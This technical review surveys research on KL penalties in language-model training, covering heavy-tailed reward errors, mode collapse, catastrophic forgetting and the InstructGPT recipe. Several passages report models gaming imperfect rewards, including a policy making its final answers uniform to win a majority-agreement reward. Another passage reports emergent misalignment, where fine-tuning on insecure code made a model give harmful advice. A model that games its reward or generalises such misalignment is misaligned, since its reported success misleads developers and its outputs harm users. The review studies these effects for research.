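In theory, a KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a reward equal to true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, with no more utility than the base model.

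When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward greatly at a small KL while its utility hardly changes. Suppose the base model writes completions with a reward above t with probability q, and the policy writes them with probability a, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. The average reward rises by about a · t or more, while the KL is roughly a · log(a/q). With a heavy tail of q = 1/t², q is 10⁻¹² at t = 1,000,000. A policy that writes such completions once in a thousand attempts gains at least 1,000 in average reward, at a KL of only 0.02 nats. The other 99.9% of its output is as good as before, so overall utility hardly changes. If the rewards were normally distributed, 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

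With this tail, the normaliser Z is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists. A real model with a length limit has finitely many completions, so its Z is finite, but its optimum could still depend heavily on a few badly misjudged texts.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are light-tailed, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the KL penalty weakens. They also adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of existing reward models, and the tails looked light. They warn that future rewards may have heavy tails, because these are common in real-world quantities. A checker that returns 0 or 1 has no tail, but it can still accept wrong solutions.

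An exploit can also incur little KL penalty because it changes only a few tokens. Some methods train without known answers and reward a completion for agreeing with the majority of its group. A policy can get this reward by making its final answers uniform, which adds little KL because the answer is short. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) removes both the reward gradient and the KL penalty from the answer tokens, so that the policy can only increase agreement by changing its reasoning. The paper proves that the KL from collapsing the reasoning grows with its length, and concludes that collapse can't happen, but this also requires the penalty to exceed the reward. If the collapsed reasoning departs from the base model by 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens, the KL is 50 nats, and the penalty at β = 0.001 is only 0.05 units of reward.

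### Variety at the optimum

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself leads to this. They call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward completion has a high probability, and show that the objective's exact optimum is often not multimodal.

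The argument uses the earlier formula for the ratio of two completions' probabilities under π*. If two completions are equally likely under the reference model, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, which the paper calls a common setting. If a rare correct answer and a common one earn equal rewards, lowering β never helps the rare one catch up.

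If the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which of the two the optimum favours. They are equally likely when

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π0(y₁) − log π0(y₂) )

In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the familiar answer a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. The two answers had log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the base model, so the formula predicts that the favoured answer changes at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The trained policy favoured the familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.1. In another simulation, a small β made the policy collapse onto the single best action, while a large β made it cover more of the good actions but also give more probability to bad ones.

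Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards instead of β. It picks an anchor z, the completion most likely under the base model among those whose reward clears a threshold. Every other completion above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π0(z) − log π0(y) )

The target multiplies π0(y) by the exponential of this reward over β, so π0(y) cancels and leaves π0(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which makes all good completions equally likely. If the base model solves a problem by algebra ten times as often as by geometry, the geometric solution gets a bonus of β · log 10 over the algebraic one, or 0.23 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

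Giving every accepted text equal probability is a strange goal for long answers. Far more correct solutions are long than short, so the exact target would put most of its probability on long ones, many of them padded or rambling. MARA probably avoids this extreme in practice because it only adjusts the rewards of completions that the policy has sampled.

When a checker gives a reward of 0 or 1, the paper's title is also stronger than its argument supports. The optimum is then exactly as varied among correct answers as the base model. It may fail the paper's test for multimodality, but only if the base model's correct answers fail it too. If a trained model gives fewer kinds of correct answer than the base model, the cause must be training or the model's limitations, not the exact optimum.

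### Other explanations for the loss of variety

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Policy gradients minimise KL(π, π*), which can be small even when π misses parts of the target π*. They argue that the policy can therefore settle on one successful answer even with a penalty towards the base model. This may be true of real training, but it is false of the exact optimum, which keeps all equally rewarded answers. Dymetman argues more narrowly that the order matters when the policy can't represent its target, and suggests minimising the KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy.

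Li and colleagues add a loss that compares the policy's relative preferences within a group of samples with exp(reward/α), normalised over the group. On a set of hard optimisation problems in text, average solution quality rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with their loss. The loss is a squared error on samples from the policy, so it can't recover an answer that the policy has stopped producing, and the gain doesn't show that the direction of the KL was the problem.

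*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) swaps the arguments of the KL penalty. The trained model used one style of solution with KL(π, π0) and several with KL(π0, π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under KL(π0, π), like the one under KL(π, π0), keeps the base model's ratios among equally rewarded answers, so the extra styles probably come from the course of training. *SAGE* (2026) describes the standard penalty as suppressing rare correct answers, but this is not true of the exact optimum.

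Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node network. They trained it first on random walks, then by policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different correct paths it gave in 100 attempts kept falling until it gave only one for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs then fell as well. With a larger penalty, the final model kept more paths but was less accurate on the training pairs.

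Wang and colleagues prove that variety does not recover on average even after the policy has become perfect. Noise alone can cause this, because their method has no baseline and still gives every sampled path a weight of 1. The updates average to zero, but each one makes the sampled path more likely, and such random steps tend to concentrate a distribution. The same reasoning suggests that GRPO would avoid this particular drift, because it gives zero weight to groups in which every answer is correct.

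With the penalty, each next node has a probability proportional to its base probability times an exponential of its chance of lying on a valid path. A valid node that the base model rarely chose therefore keeps some probability but can't become very common. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why researchers disagree about the penalty, since it helps a base model that is already capable but limits a weak one.

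*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes mode collapse to the reward objective and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. The paper's method divides each reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. The objective then favours a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and the KL coefficient β only sets how close the policy stays to the base model.

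One value of β can also be too weak for easy prompts and too strong for hard ones. On prompts the base model already solves fairly often, training can gain reward by sharpening, which means concentrating probability on solutions that are already common. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* uses the pass@k formula from earlier to choose a separate coefficient for each prompt. With a nominal β of 0.25 and k = 4, the effective β is about 0.65 on a prompt the base model solves one time in five and 0.17 on one it solves one time in a thousand. The method estimates these success rates once, before training, and then needs only single completions. The paper reports that it matched direct training on groups of k completions with a fraction of the sampling.

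The paper also uses the prompt-specific β in DPO. With a deterministic checker, the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on β, so any benefit must come from the path training takes.

### Unwanted behaviour outside the task

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the original demonstration, training on insecure code led a model to give harmful advice on everyday questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty prevents this effect.

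They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy plus β times the KL from the original model, measured on the same training texts. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the trained domain. Averaged over the four datasets, the results in per cent were:

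| β | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The last column shows how well the model learned the behaviour it was trained on. At β = 0.03, general misalignment fell by 43% while the trained behaviour was almost unchanged, so the penalty is somewhat selective. At β = 0.1, general misalignment fell by 91%, but the trained behaviour also fell by about half. These figures come from single runs. For the legal data at β = 0.1, the paper reports general misalignment of 2.2% in one place and 3.0% in another, which gives some idea of the noise.

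A penalty on all change also restricts harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, but with the penalty at β = 0.1 the model scored no more than 1%, the same as before training. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The swapped operators may be harder to learn under the penalty because they contradict what the base model confidently predicts, so learning them needs large log-ratios. Learning Faroese may mostly change predictions the base model was unsure of.

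Mixing in ordinary safe data gave a better trade-off. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Adding 5% of such data cut general misalignment to about 1% and left the trained behaviour intact. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues, where a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread again.

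Their one RL sweep measured only learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 school mathematics problems, using three seeds for each value of the KL coefficient β. Accuracy on new problems was 66.3% before training. After training, it was 90.7% at β = 0, 87.7% at 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1. Shah and colleagues also found higher accuracy at smaller β in their stable runs.

At β = 1, the average reward also ended below the base model's, at 6.04 against 6.49. This is odd because the base model's KL penalty is zero, so a policy that exactly maximises reward minus penalty can't have a lower average reward than the base model. The drop must have come from noisy or approximate updates, or from a difference between training and evaluation.

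### A KL term in supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage abilities a model already had. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. Each run used 1,000 examples and updated a number of parameters equal to less than 0.5% of the model's total. Even so, the 14-billion-parameter model lost an average of 20.9 points across six general benchmarks and scored lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did before fine-tuning.

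They tried two remedies. One was a KL penalty towards the original model. The other was approximate replay, which mixes in ordinary web text similar to what the model saw in pretraining. The table gives averages over four model sizes, with seven seeds for each task and setting. Forgetting is the drop on the general benchmarks, and learning is the gain in similarity to the reference answers on the new task:

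| β | Forgetting, no replay | Learning, no replay | Forgetting, three replay texts per example | Learning, three replay texts per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

At β = 0.01, the KL penalty alone removed nearly all forgetting but also about a quarter of the learning. At β = 0.001, it did not reduce learning, but it cut forgetting by only a little under half. Riemer and colleagues report that combining replay with β = 0.001 reduced forgetting more than sevenfold with no loss of learning. Replay alone already cut forgetting to about a third.

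Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, saw no benefit from adding a KL penalty to plain supervised training, but they measured accuracy in the trained domain. If the penalty mainly protects other abilities, that measurement would not show its benefit.

### Why values of β do not transfer

At β = 0.1, about half of the trained behaviour remained in one of these two supervised studies, and little more than a quarter of the learning remained in the other. The studies used different measures, but their training also differed. Both used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen model, with the same rank and a learning rate of 0.0001. However, Kaczér and colleagues used a variant that multiplies the adapter's output by 11.3, while Riemer and colleagues multiplied it by 2. The same learning rate therefore moves the two models by different amounts in the same number of steps.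 Since neither run trains to the exact optimum, this affects how far each model drifts at any given β.

Other choices change the objective itself. In the table below, the nominal β is always 0.1. The right-hand column gives the coefficient that would have the same effect with rewards of 0 and 1, a KL summed over the whole completion and a fixed base model:

| Change to the setup | Equivalent β |
|---|---|
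| None | 0.1 |
| Rewards of −1 and 1 | 0.05 |
| Reward divided by its standard deviation, success rate 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Reward divided by its standard deviation, success rate 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Four stages, with the base model reset after each | 0.025 |
| KL averaged over 500 tokens, reward term not averaged | 0.0002 |

The rows on standard deviations assume large groups, and the row on resets assumes that each stage reaches its optimum. Averaging the penalty over tokens makes no difference if the code averages the reward term the same way. If it averages only one of these terms, their relative weight changes by a factor equal to the text's length, so the penalty gets weaker or stronger as answers grow longer.

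A mismatch of this kind could explain the failure to learn swapped operators. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million. If cross-entropy and KL are both averaged per token, the combined loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when that token has a probability of about 0.7, which would be substantial learning. Summing the KL over a 50-token text while averaging the cross-entropy would raise the effective β to 5 and lower the optimal probability to about 0.02. Too few training steps could also explain the failure.

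Rescaling β can't account for the choice of KL estimator, because k3 in the loss changes the formula for the optimum, and the gradient of k1 in the loss averages to zero on samples from the current policy, whatever β is.

Comparing runs by the KL they reach, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did, is more informative than comparing them by β. So is fixing a target KL and adjusting β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Even then, a report of the KL has to give the order of the two models, the prompts used to measure it, and whether it is per token or per completion.

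## Forgetting and distance from the base model

Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A KL penalty should limit this, since a policy identical to the base model has forgotten nothing. Yet many developers now train without the penalty, and their models seem to keep most of their abilities. One explanation is that the KL divergence from the base model determines how much a model forgets, and that reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small even without a penalty. The second claim has better evidence than the first.

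### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose a benchmark gives each completion a score f(y) between 0 and 1. For one prompt, fine-tuning changes the average score by

Σ ( π(y) − π0(y) ) · f(y)

This sum is largest when f is 1 wherever the policy is more likely than the base model to write y, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some completions to others. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance to √(KL/2), with the KL in nats and the two models in either order. Therefore

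change in average score ≤ √(KL/2)

| KL on the benchmark's prompts (nats) | Largest change in score that the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

The bound is nearly exact for small changes around a score of one half. A model whose success rate falls from 55% to 45% must have moved by at least 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the bound is 1, so it allows any change in score. Few fine-tuned models stay close enough for a useful guarantee, because the KL is measured over whole completions. For a 500-token answer, 0.02 nats averages 0.00004 nats per token.

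The bound from Pinsker's inequality also requires the KL on the benchmark's own prompts. A model trained on chemistry questions could in principle give almost the same chemistry answers as before and write much worse code, because the KL on one prompt doesn't constrain the model's distribution on another. If the KL on the new task does predict forgetting on old ones, the network's shared parameters explain it, not Pinsker's inequality.

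### The case for KL as a predictor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim an "empirical forgetting law", in which KL(π0, π), averaged over the prompts of the new task, predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of hyperparameter settings for GRPO and for supervised fine-tuning. GRPO used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. The supervised runs imitated correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and from GPT-4o in chemistry. They measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

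GRPO improved the new task and left the other scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy on the new task caused much more forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in the other scores. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same contrast when tested on opening and closing drawers, which it could already do. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry had much the same trade-off in 7B and 14B Qwen models as in the 3B model.

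The two methods trained on unequal data. GRPO sampled 64 completions per prompt, while the supervised mathematics and chemistry data had one answer per prompt. Having a single answer makes its particular wording easier to memorise.

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that they could run many more experiments and train fully in each one. The network is given a picture of a digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. One set of supervised labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and 1 or 5 at random for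 odd ones.

When they plotted forgetting against KL(π0, π), the RL and supervised runs fell on one curve. A quadratic in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), more than the same fit did with any other quantity they measured:

| Predictor | R² in the parity task |
|---|---|
| KL(π0, π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π, π0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
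| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |

For the language models, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. R² can mislead when it pools RL runs, which have a low KL and little forgetting, with supervised runs, which have more of both, because any quantity that separates the two groups will correlate with forgetting. The two arbitrary labellings are better evidence, because they gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting but the same curve of forgetting against KL.

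For each image, they also calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the base model and sampled training labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL at the same accuracy, so supervised losses don't inherently cause more forgetting. The paper defines this distribution by minimising KL(π0, q), which is infinite for every q that never gives a wrong label, because the base model gives wrong digits some probability. They presumably minimised KL(q, π0) instead, which gives the filtered model from earlier (the base model conditioned on success).

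### Four objectives

RL differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. It trains on the policy's own samples, and it usually lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two with four objectives on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the completions | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
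| Other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, another name for rejection fine-tuning on fresh samples, behaved like GRPO and reached the same accuracy as the offline methods at a much smaller KL. Its similarity to GRPO fits the earlier mathematics, in which wrong answers add no new direction to the average update on fresh samples. SimPO, a logistic loss on the difference between the log-probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

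SimPO's score leaves out the base model, so this experiment doesn't show how much a model would forget if trained with a loss on log-ratios, such as DPO's. Unlike the online answers, the offline ones both came from other models and stayed fixed during training.

### Does policy gradient find the closest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues support their results with a theorem for a finite set of completions and a reward of 0 or 1. Under this theorem, policy gradient converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π, π0) among those that always succeed and that the model can represent. The proof treats each update as two steps. The first conditions the current policy on success, which gives the distribution closest to it that always succeeds. The second fits the policy to this distribution by maximum likelihood.

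The detailed version makes these assumptions:

- The available policies form an exponential family, meaning that their log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term.
- Every policy in the family gives every completion some probability (full support).
- At least one policy in the family always succeeds.
- Each fit is exact, or the errors of all the fits add up to a finite total.

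The second and third assumptions contradict each other whenever a wrong completion exists, because a policy with full support gives that completion nonzero probability. The theorem therefore needs the family to include its limits. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, so real training may not reach the closest solution.

The condition on errors is also a problem, because a policy-gradient update takes only a small step towards the fitted distribution. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The base model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. One exact fit would produce the filtered model, where A is still four times as likely as B. Small steps along the exact gradient of expected reward instead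 raise A's score four times as fast as B's at the start, because A is four times as likely. A is about ten times as likely as B by the time the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and about thirty times as likely at 99%. In the limit, B's probability goes to zero and the KL from the base model reaches log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats, compared with log 2 = 0.69 nats for the filtered model.

Policy gradient thus stays fairly close to the base model in this example without finding the closest solution. Most of its advantage over supervised training on another model's answers arises because a policy that learns from its own samples can't easily move to text it never writes, while a dataset can contain any text. If the other model's solutions have 400 tokens, and the base model's log-probability for each token is on average 0.5 nats lower than the other model's, then supervised training imitates a distribution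 200 nats from the base model.

The theorem uses KL(π, π0), while the forgetting law uses KL(π0, π). In the earlier example with a base success rate of 20%, KL(π, π0) levels off at 1.61 nats as the success rate approaches 100%. KL(π0, π) grows without bound, from 1.36 nats at a 90% success rate to 3.19 at 99% and 6.87 at 99.99%. A small KL(π, π0) therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL(π0, π), which is the best predictor of forgetting.

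### Fresh samples and old ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, a different group from the developers of NFT, separated the source of the samples from their age. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. After training on one task they tested the others, along with competition mathematics and two safety datasets. For the larger models, the table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points:

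| Model and trained task | Supervised, answers from a 70B model | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
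| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The REINFORCE column tests a rival explanation. Lai and colleagues had reported in 2025 that RL forgets less, but attributed this to how it calculates advantages. Chen and colleagues describe their claim as one about implicit regularisation by a particular advantage estimator, and Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as one about the benefit of learning from negative examples. REINFORCE has no advantage estimator, and with rewards of 0 and 1 its reward term ignores wrong answers, yet it also forgot little. It often learned less than GRPO, which might partly explain why. But on Countdown with Qwen it gained slightly more than supervised fine-tuning and lost nothing elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning lost 29.2 points. Together with the result for 1–0 Reinforce, this makes it unlikely that negative examples are the main reason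 RL forgets less.

Chen and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model, sampling five attempts per prompt. Training on the model's own text was not enough to prevent forgetting. After training on MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 points after imitating the 70B model and 0.3 after GRPO.

This result is hard to reconcile with the parity task result, where supervised training on labels from the filtered model caused less forgetting than RL did. The two experiments have the same ideal target. The difference is probably due to the size of the output space. A network can learn the proportions of five correct digits from randomly sampled labels, but five long completions are a tiny sample of a model's possible answers. Two passes over them can teach the model their exact wording, and the policy ends up much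 further from the base model than the filtered model is. In the Princeton experiments, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but performance on the trained task then improved less, even with more passes over the data.

Drawing new samples at the start of each pass largely solved the problem. This version of rejection fine-tuning matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with mild forgetting or none. Supervised training on completions saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO. So the samples don't have to come from the latest policy, which greatly reduces the compute needed to limit forgetting.

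Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of fresh samples to the order of the KL, which is KL(policy, target) for RL and KL(target, policy) for supervised training. They illustrate this with a simulation in which the target is a pair of bell curves, a large peak for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. When the policy had a single peak, RL lost slightly more of the old peak than supervised training did, 0.70 of the overlap compared with 0.64. When the policy started with two peaks, supervised training lost 0.12, while RL moved the second peak and left the first largely intact. RL also began to forget when the new peak was far enough away. The simulation favours RL to some extent, because the supervised runs drew samples only from the new peak and so had no data on the old knowledge they were meant to preserve.

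### Learning from documents

A developer who wants to teach a model new facts usually has documents but no reward, so RL isn't an option. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four models on synthetic news and on biomedical text. In one baseline, the initial model first rewrote each document in its own words. Training on these rewrites did not reliably reduce forgetting. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.7 on IFEval before training on the news, 65.8 after training on the original documents, and 63.9 after training on the rewritten ones.

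Their own method leaves the documents unchanged and replaces the labels. A frozen copy of the model reads the start of a document and gives a full probability distribution for each token of the next sentence. The model being trained is given only that sentence and learns to match these distributions. At the highest learning rate they compared, Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.4 points on IFEval with this method, compared with 14.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, and it also learned more of the news.

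A model can therefore learn from text it didn't write without forgetting as much, if the labels come from its own predictions. This result is more consistent with the parity experiment than with a strict rule about on-policy data. In both cases, the training target was close to the model's existing predictions, apart from the new information.

### Tests with less favourable results

Chen and colleagues measured KL(π0, π) on the trained task for their smaller models, using 100 evaluation examples. The table gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the KL:

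| Model and trained task | Old samples from the initial model | Answers from a 70B model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
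| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as the forgetting law predicts. But in four of the six rows, the supervised run with the larger KL forgot less than the other supervised run. Over all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52.

The amount of forgetting at a given KL also varies widely between tasks. GRPO moved Qwen by 34.9 nats on Countdown, and the model lost 0.9 points elsewhere. Rejection fine-tuning on old samples moved it by only 3.0 nats on MMLU, and it lost 14.0 points. A developer could not set a safe KL limit on one of these tasks and use it for the other.

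Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with forgetting on IFEval and on a set of hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Training documents | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations for the biomedical documents are negative. Each is based on only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the four does. Training on the biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, which left less variation to predict. These results are too weak to refute the forgetting law, though they don't confirm it either.

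The abilities a model loses follow a stronger pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news, Qwen2.5-7B lost 25.4 points in mathematics and 14.9 on IFEval, but only 1.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. A single KL for the news documents can't explain these differences. The largest losses were in the abilities that had improved most between the pretrained model and its finished version. Across the tested abilities, the correlation between this earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning seems to push a model part of the way back towards its pretrained state, so what it forgets depends on how it acquired each ability as well as on how far fine-tuning moves it.

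Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, compared forgetting within RL alone, which avoids pooling RL with supervised runs. They trained four models on mathematics: two of their own, each with 1.2 billion parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and tested the optimisers AdamW and Muon at many learning rates.

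In the 1.2B models, a larger KL(π0, π) generally came with a larger rise in loss on held-out pretraining and chat text, but its link with benchmark scores was less consistent. In the Qwen3 models, a larger KL usually came with worse scores on the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues had used, but it had no consistent positive association with loss on general text and chat. Qwen3's pretraining data is unknown, so Zhao and colleagues had to use other text instead, which may explain the weak link with loss.

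In all four models, the optimiser with the lower KL at its best learning rate also had the better average on the six benchmarks. The gaps were only 0.02 to 0.65 points, though, and if KL and benchmark scores were unrelated, they would still agree in all four models about one time in sixteen. The comparison is stronger evidence about weight changes. Muon changed the weights of Qwen3-1.7B 3.7 times as much as AdamW did, by the usual measure of a matrix's size, without causing substantial forgetting, and the average benchmark score rose slightly with both optimisers. This supports the finding in *RL's Razor* that distance in the weights is a poor guide to forgetting.

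### Whether an explicit penalty is necessary

*RL's Razor* found little forgetting with GRPO and no KL penalty, so the penalty can't have been the cause. Chen and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training with β = 0.05 and β = 0. The trade-off between gains and forgetting was similar for both, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. For short runs on tasks with an automatic checker, sampling from the current policy appears to give most of the protection against forgetting.

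Supervised fine-tuning has no such protection, and adding a penalty on the training text did not reliably provide it in the document experiments. With β = 0.1, Qwen2.5-3B kept nearly all of its mathematical ability after training on the news, scoring 36.2 compared with 23.9 without the penalty, but it learned less of the news. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 49.9 before training to 27.6 with the same penalty, only slightly better than the 24.5 it scored without one.

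These results don't show that RL without a penalty is safe in longer runs. The language models in these RL comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters and trained for one or two passes over the data. Sampling from the latest policy slows drift but doesn't limit the total, for the same reason that a penalty against the latest policy doesn't limit it. The rewards were also mostly automatic checks of correctness, so the policies had few chances to exploit errors in a learned reward. Benchmark accuracy would not reveal a loss of variety in the outputs.

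A developer who wants to protect particular abilities could instead penalise the KL on prompts that exercise them. Pinsker's inequality would then apply to those abilities directly, but it would guarantee little unless the KL stayed within a few hundredths of a nat per answer.

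## What developers report about large training runs

Some developers of large models publish their training recipes. OpenAI used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for InstructGPT in 2022. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1, and several teams dropped the penalty in 2025. These coefficients aren't on a common scale, so the reasons and side effects that developers report are more informative.

### InstructGPT: a penalty and a pretraining loss

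InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and Lambert lists it among the canonical recipes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labellers, then trained a reward model on labellers' rankings, and finally ran PPO. The PPO reward included a penalty of 0.02 times the log-ratio between the policy and the supervised model.

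Under the Bradley–Terry model, if labellers prefer one answer to another 55% of the time, the preferred answer's reward is 0.20 higher. At β = 0.02, the target distribution multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it strongly favours answers that people only slightly prefer. OpenAI's run used 256,000 completions and about 4,000 gradient steps, which probably left the policy well short of the target distribution.

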